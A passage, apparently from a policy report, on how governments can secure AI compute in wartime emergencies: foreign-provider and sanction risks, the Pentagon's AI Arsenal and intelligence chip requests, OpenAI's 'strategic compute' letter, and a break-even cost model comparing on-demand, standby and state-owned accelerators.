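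The government of a foreign provider's parent company may want the same capacity. In April 2020 the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get masks from the American manufacturer 3M and asked it to stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, and within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks, mainly from its factories in China, and keep exporting. Canada got its masks because 3M had spare supply elsewhere, which a cloud provider might not have in a worldwide shortage of accelerators.

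The United States could reduce the compute available to European allies without sending an order to a European data centre. If it took 50,000 accelerators at home, the displaced customers would look for others, and some would rent them in Frankfurt or London before a European ministry could claim that capacity. It could also restrict exports of new chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of accelerators to most countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

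Sanctions can interrupt access too. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court. Ukraine's move to foreign clouds went well partly because the providers' home governments supported it.

A data centre on a state's own soil solves some of these problems, because local courts and police can reach the building, the data stays under local law, and staff can be citizens with security clearance. But the building holds only what the provider has installed, as British customers found when Azure's UK South region was full. A government that seized a foreign-run site would also need the provider's software, its updates and the engineers who understand them. Without these, officials would probably have to wipe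 the servers and install their own system, which could take weeks.

Providers now sell products that reduce this dependence. In January 2026 AWS opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, which a German company runs with staff who live in the EU. AWS says the service can keep running if it is cut off from the rest of AWS, but Amazon still owns it and has to obey American orders. Germany's armed forces have ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in their own data centres with no connection to Google. Nobody abroad could quickly switch that system off, though it would deteriorate without updates and spare parts. Neither arrangement guarantees more accelerators when a ministry's needs triple.

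Nearly twenty countries, including Britain, Italy and Japan, have security-of-supply arrangements with the Pentagon that let them ask it to put a priority rating on their orders with American companies. The arrangements aren't binding, and the Pentagon would decide each request during an emergency in which it might want the same machines. A state that intends to rely on one could ask now whether a rating would cover cloud capacity and apply to machines outside the United States.

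## State-owned capacity and the cost of each option

A government that owns its accelerators can use them without a provider's consent or a priority rating, but it has to order them years before it needs them and replace them as they age. In 2026 the US administration asked for large sums for government-owned accelerators for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

### The Pentagon's AI Arsenal

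The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for a programme called AI Arsenal in its budget for the year that began in October 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The department had been paying for "scattered clusters" of GPUs and wanted one planned set of sites instead, with the buildings and their first chips funded in the same programme. An official told DefenseScoop that the government would own this infrastructure and use it to support AI across the whole federal government as well as the military.

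In his May testimony, Stanley described three tiers of sites. The table adds an estimate of how many accelerators each site could power, using the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts for an H100. Newer chips draw more power, so a site would hold fewer of them, though each chip would do more work.

| Tier | Power of each site | H100s it could power | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Compute Centers | 100 megawatts or more | 71,000 or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
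| Regional Compute Centers | 10 megawatts or more | 7,100 or more | Adapting models to one part of the world |
| Modular Tactical Compute | Up to 1 megawatt | Up to 700 | Analysing drone footage and signals near the fighting |

The tactical units are "data centers in a box" that can travel by truck, train or ship and work without a network connection. They partly solve the problem Amazon's sites had in the Gulf, because an enemy has to find a mobile unit before attacking it, and the military can replace any it loses. But each unit is small, so a reserve of 10,000 H100s, which would need about 14 megawatts, would take more than a dozen of them or one modest regional centre.

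AI Arsenal looks enormous compared with publicly known wartime demand. At a total cost of $2 per accelerator-hour over five years, its $29.5 billion would pay for about 337,000 accelerators, while the Maven targeting system probably needed fewer than 3,000 on its busiest day. The money would buy fewer in practice because hardened, accredited buildings cost more than ordinary ones, and the Maven estimate relies on token counts that leave out image analysis. Even so, the request makes sense only if the Pentagon plans to train its own models and use the machines every day.

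The Pentagon's request is small beside what industry spends. In the autumn of 2026, Amazon's total capital spending exceeded $29.5 billion about every five weeks. Stanley told Congress that his office "must not outspend" the private sector, which had put more than $400 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, and should harness its work instead. He also said that the Pentagon would use industry's existing capacity while it built its own sites, so it expects to keep renting.

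### Chips for the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to get the newest chips for the spy agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Part of the money would pay for sites that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chip, which needs liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, but the administration was moving $800 million from elsewhere in the budget to get some capacity sooner.

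The agencies run their classified models mostly on AWS's classified cloud, so a large share of the money would probably go to dedicated machines that a company operates. Commercial customers don't compete for those machines or share their cost.

Officials said the shortage had kept the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, which need Grace Blackwell chips. OpenAI's ordinary customers were already using those versions in commercial data centres, which strengthens the case that the American government lacked accredited capacity more than compute in general. The agencies could have worked on some problems in commercial data centres too, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. Money could not solve the problem quickly, because companies can't convert a commercial data centre to classified work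 at short notice.

The NSA got round the shortage by continuing to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which also runs on the previous generation of chips, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An agency with older chips can therefore sometimes use a new model, but only if the developer has made one that runs on those chips.

### What Congress had decided by December 2026

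By early December 2026 Congress had approved none of the AI Arsenal request. The administration had sought about $1.1 trillion for defence through ordinary annual spending bills and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass certain kinds of spending. The $350 billion included at least part of the AI Arsenal money. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters in April that the department had put priorities there to have more flexibility over how and when it spent the money, MeriTalk reported.

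Reports of the request's size differ. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts government-owned AI infrastructure in the reconciliation package at $46 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had no funding in earlier years and depended entirely on reconciliation. Neither article explains how its figure relates to the $29.5 billion.

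Reconciliation needed almost every Republican vote in the House. By June the Republican chairs of the Senate appropriations committee and its defence subcommittee said they didn't expect the package to happen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Democrats won both chambers in November. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the package was probably dead and said the administration was looking at "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

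Some of the money could have moved into the ordinary spending bill, to which the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion in November. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists new multi-year munitions contracts, missile defence and the F-35 fighter, which together seem to account for about $56 billion. Even if the remaining $13 billion had all gone to AI Arsenal, it would have covered less than half of the request, and MeriTalk doesn't name AI infrastructure among the priorities that moved. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that House appropriators added a requirement in June for scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases.

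Neither bill had become law. The government was still running on the stopgap that also kept the Defense Production Act in force, and stopgaps normally continue existing programmes without letting departments start new ones. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a stopgap lasting the whole year as a distinct possibility. The intelligence agencies' $9 billion request is harder to follow because it was secret.

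A one-off sum can pay for a compute reserve's building, but a state has to replace the chips every few years and pay the staff every month. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that programmes given one-off funding through reconciliation get no extension under a stopgap spending bill, and that departments spend the money slowly. Almost a year after the previous reconciliation package passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share.

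A standby retainer would have a different weakness in the American budget. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that military commands pay for most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which the Iran war drained. The White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June included no dedicated money for that software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from more funding. But his point about the accounts applies to any recurring service, and a retainer would probably be paid from the same accounts. Officials would then be most tempted to cancel it during a war.

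### OpenAI's request for "strategic compute"

Four days after the report on the spy agencies' chips, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for more government computing. He called for "strategic compute", a dedicated and ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators that would be secure, "refreshable" and under government control. He argued that the government must arrange compute before it needs it, because models improve within months while adding capacity takes much longer.

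Lehane compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the emergency oil stock that the United States keeps against supply disruptions, while conceding that there were "distinctions". The biggest is that nobody can store accelerator-hours. Another, suggested by the word "refreshable", is that an old chip may not run the newest model, whereas old oil still burns. The comparison still supports the political argument that a state should pay for access to a critical resource before a crisis interrupts it.

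His example doesn't resemble an oil stock either. Los Alamos National Laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer soon after the model became available because the machine was already there. But Venado is a working research machine, so it supports the case for buying government computers for everyday use rather than keeping them ready for emergencies. The letter doesn't say how much capacity the government should have, what it would cost, or what the machines would do in a year without an emergency.

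OpenAI has an interest here because it sells the models that would run on these machines. Classified networks couldn't run the newest versions of ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Mythos worked on the chips they already had, so new chips would remove an obstacle that affected OpenAI more than its rival. OpenAI also buys vast amounts of compute, though, and a large government order would compete with it for chips. These interests don't make Lehane's argument wrong, and officials told the New York Times about the same shortage, but they are a reason to get the estimate of how much compute the government needs from someone who isn't selling to it.

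### Lead times and the ageing of chips

New infrastructure normally takes three to five years, according to Stanley. If Congress had approved AI Arsenal in the spring of 2027, the large sites might have opened between 2030 and 2032. A permitting law that Congress sent to Trump on 1 December 2026 could shorten this a little, though it doesn't speed up transformer deliveries. It generally gives agencies two years to complete an environmental impact statement and then 90 days to issue any remaining approvals, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). It also limits the government's ability to revoke permits that an earlier administration granted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), which helps a project that will last through at least one presidential election.

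Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so three to five generations may appear while a site is under construction. A state that buys the chips together with the building risks opening it with old ones. It would do better to secure the land, power and cooling first and order the chips last, as Microsoft does. It should also build in more power and cooling than current chips need, since the switch to liquid cooling is one reason the intelligence agencies were caught unprepared.

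Reserved chips become outdated even if nobody uses them. Suppose a state keeps 10,000 accelerators and replaces the oldest quarter every year, so each chip serves for four years. If the newest models run only on chips less than two years old, the state pays for 10,000 accelerators but can use only about half of them for those models. The older chips can still search images or run smaller models, so how much this matters depends on the emergency.

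A standby agreement largely avoids this, because the provider replaces its chips to keep commercial customers. But the contract has to require a recent type of accelerator. If it names a chip that was current at signing, the provider can move its oldest machines into the enrolled hall.

### What 10,000 accelerators cost in a quiet year

Suppose a state may need 10,000 accelerators in an emergency and each costs $2 an hour to own. Most of the inputs below are illustrative.

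| Option | Yearly cost without an emergency | Chance of getting the machines |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | Nothing | 30% |
| Standby, with a retainer of 20% of the full cost | $35 million | 90% |
| Owned and idle | $175 million | 100% |

Paying in advance is worthwhile if

q × N × H × V × (s − a) > premium

The symbols mean:

- q: the chance of an emergency in a given year
- N: the number of accelerators the state needs
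- H: the length of the emergency in hours
- V: what the state loses for each accelerator-hour it needs and can't get, after subtracting what it would have paid for that hour
- s: the chance that the arrangement delivers the machines
- a: the chance that the state could have got them on demand anyway
- premium: the extra yearly cost of the arrangement

In an emergency lasting 60 days, or 1,440 hours, the state would need 14.4 million accelerator-hours. At V = $20, going without all of them would cost it $288 million. Standby raises the chance of getting the machines from 30% to 90%, so it saves an average of 60% of that sum, or $173 million, per emergency. The retainer is $35 million a year, so standby breaks even if the yearly risk of an emergency is about 20%, or one every five years.

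| Choice | Break-even risk if V = $20 | Break-even risk if V = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Standby instead of on demand | 20% a year | 2% a year |
| Idle ownership instead of on demand | 87% a year | 9% a year |
| Idle ownership instead of standby | Never | 49% a year |

For a state that can get a good standby agreement, the last row is the relevant comparison. Owning the machines costs $140 million a year more than standby and adds only ten percentage points of certainty. At V = $20, the state would need almost five such emergencies every year to justify the extra cost. Comparing ownership only with doing nothing makes it look much better than it is.

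The table also overstates the reliability of ownership because it assumes that owned machines are always available. If a fault or a missile disabled the state's site in one emergency out of ten, ownership would be no more reliable than standby and would cost five times as much.

Rent shifts the results a little. A state pays for the hours it uses under standby and on demand, but it has already paid for the hours on its own machines. Suppose rent is $4 an hour and V is the full $20 loss before subtracting rent. Standby then breaks even at 25% instead of 20%, and ownership at 80% instead of 87%.

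### Real prices

The $2 figure is lower than what a state would pay a provider. The table uses the prices Sochat and Milroy collected for AWS machines with eight H100s, divided by eight, and Zhu's assumption about what an accelerator costs.

| Price of an accelerator-hour | Basis | 10,000 held for a year | 20% retainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Illustrative | $175 million | $35 million |
| $2.50 | Zhu's cost assumption | $219 million | $44 million |
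| $3.93 | AWS, booked in advance | $344 million | $69 million |
| $6.88 to $11.56 | AWS, on demand | $603 million to $1.01 billion | $121 million to $202 million |

At $3.93 an hour, standby breaks even at a yearly risk of about 40% if V is $20 and 4% if V is $200. Holding all 10,000 machines as ordinary capacity reservations is the most expensive option here because the state would usually pay the on-demand price. The table excludes hardened buildings and guards, so a government site would also cost more than $2 an hour. The 20% retainer is a guess with no market price behind it, and a provider might want much more in a boom.

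### Which input matters most

For a given V, the size of the reserve doesn't affect the break-even risk, because the premium and the avoided loss both grow in proportion to N. But V falls as the reserve grows, because a state gives its first thousand accelerators to its most important work and its last thousand to less important work. The sensible size is the point at which the premium for one more machine equals the loss it is expected to avoid.

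The other inputs do change the result. The table shows the effect of varying each one alone for standby at V = $20, where the baseline break-even risk is 20%.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a missing accelerator-hour (V) | $20 | $5 to $200 | 81% to 2% |
| Length of the emergency (H) | 60 days | 14 to 180 days | 87% to 7% |
| Chance of getting machines on demand (a) | 30% | 0% to 70% | 14% to 61% |
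| Chance that standby delivers (s) | 90% | 50% to 100% | 61% to 17% |
| Retainer | 20% of full cost | 10% to 50% | 10% to 51% |

V matters most, mainly because it is the hardest to estimate. In the formula, a tenfold error in V has the same effect as a tenfold error in H. But officials can estimate H from past emergencies (the strikes on Iran lasted 38 days, and the airlift for the Gulf War about nine months). They have little basis for choosing between $20 and $200 for an hour of image analysis that didn't happen. A ministry could start by asking what it did the last time it had too few machines, and what losses the delay caused.

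If a glut raised the chance of getting machines on demand to 90%, s − a would be zero, and standby would be worthless however large the loss. A state that signed a ten-year contract in 2026 might be paying in 2029 for access that anyone could get. This is an argument for shorter contracts, or for a retainer that falls when spot prices do.

Nobody knows the risk of an emergency, but the Civil Reserve Air Fleet gives a rough guide. The US military has activated it three times in 75 years, or about 4% a year. At that rate, standby beats buying on demand if V is more than about $100, and idle ownership beats standby only if V is more than about $2,400. Without a standby agreement, owning machines is worthwhile if V is above roughly $430. A state that borders a hostile one would use a higher risk, and all three thresholds would fall in proportion.

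Ownership costs more per hour if the chips have a shorter useful life. Suppose the $2 hourly cost is based on five years of use and capital makes up 87% of it, the share Kingsley estimated. If the chips are useful for only three years, the cost rises to about $3.16 an hour, and holding 10,000 of them costs $277 million a year. At V = $20, owning idle chips would then be worthwhile only with more than one emergency a year, even compared with buying on demand.

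### Peacetime work that can be stopped

A state can use its machines for routine work between emergencies. If that work is worth $1 an hour per accelerator, the net cost of owning 10,000 accelerators falls from $175 million to $88 million a year, and ownership breaks even with on-demand rental at a yearly emergency risk of 43% instead of 87%. If the work is worth $1.60 an hour, the net cost is $35 million, the same as the standby retainer. Ownership would then be the better choice if it were more reliable.

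Owning machines saves the state money even without counting emergencies if they run work that would otherwise go to AWS, because owning costs $2 an hour and AWS charges $3.93. A state should therefore base the size of its own fleet on its everyday needs. Only the part of the fleet whose work can stop for two months counts as a reserve. If an agency has 10,000 busy accelerators and can pause the work on 4,000 of them for that long, its reserve is 4,000.

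That fraction tends to shrink as analysts come to depend on models every day, because officials can't then switch the models off in a crisis, and analysts will use many of their peacetime tools more in a war. Training is easier to stop because a run can save its progress and resume later, though this delays the model. Pausing half the training at a single 100-megawatt centre in AI Arsenal would free about 35,000 accelerators, more than ten times the highest estimate for Maven's busiest day. The national centres could serve as a reserve if the Pentagon decided in advance which training runs would stop and had fast enough connections to the people who needed the machines, though Stanley didn't describe them that way.

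### A small owned core, standby and on-demand capacity

V varies with the type of work, so a single arrangement for all 10,000 accelerators is wasteful. Suppose 1,000 of them would do work such as checking targets, where each missing hour costs $3,000. Another 6,000 would retrain models and search archives, at $200 an hour, and the last 3,000 would do work such as drafting reports, at $20 an hour. The table uses the same 60-day emergency and a 4% yearly risk.

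| Plan | Paid each year | Average yearly loss from missing machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on demand | Nothing | $172 million | $172 million |
| All owned and idle | $175 million | Nothing | $175 million |
| All on standby | $35 million | $25 million | $60 million |
| 1,000 owned, 6,000 on standby, 3,000 on demand | $39 million | $9 million | $48 million |

The mix costs $12 million a year less than putting everything on standby. About $8 million of that comes from not paying a retainer for the least valuable work. The owned core saves only about $3 million, and on these figures it would lose money at $2,000 an hour instead of $3,000.

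The stronger argument for the core is speed. The calculation treats standby machines as available immediately, but airlines in the reserve fleet get up to 48 hours to prepare their aircraft. If a compute provider took as long, the state would lose two days of its most urgent work in every emergency, which would add about $5 million a year to the cost of relying on standby for that work. Staff also have to know how to use the core, which is easiest if it does some of the same work every day.

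While the provider clears the standby machines, the state should also request on-demand machines for its least urgent work. To do that, it needs a large quota and software that can run in more than one provider's cloud.

The mix relies on its parts failing separately. A cyberattack on one large provider could cut off both the standby and on-demand machines, and a state whose core runs on the same provider's software might lose all three. So it is worth paying somewhat more to have the standby agreement with one company and the on-demand account with another.

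The calculation assumes that costs grow in proportion to the number of machines, so its result doesn't depend on the size of the reserve. But an accredited hall needs guards, cleared engineers and a secure network whether it holds 100 accelerators or 1,000, so a state-owned core costs a small country more per machine. Two or three allies could share a hall, provided they agree beforehand whose work runs first if the same war involves all of them.
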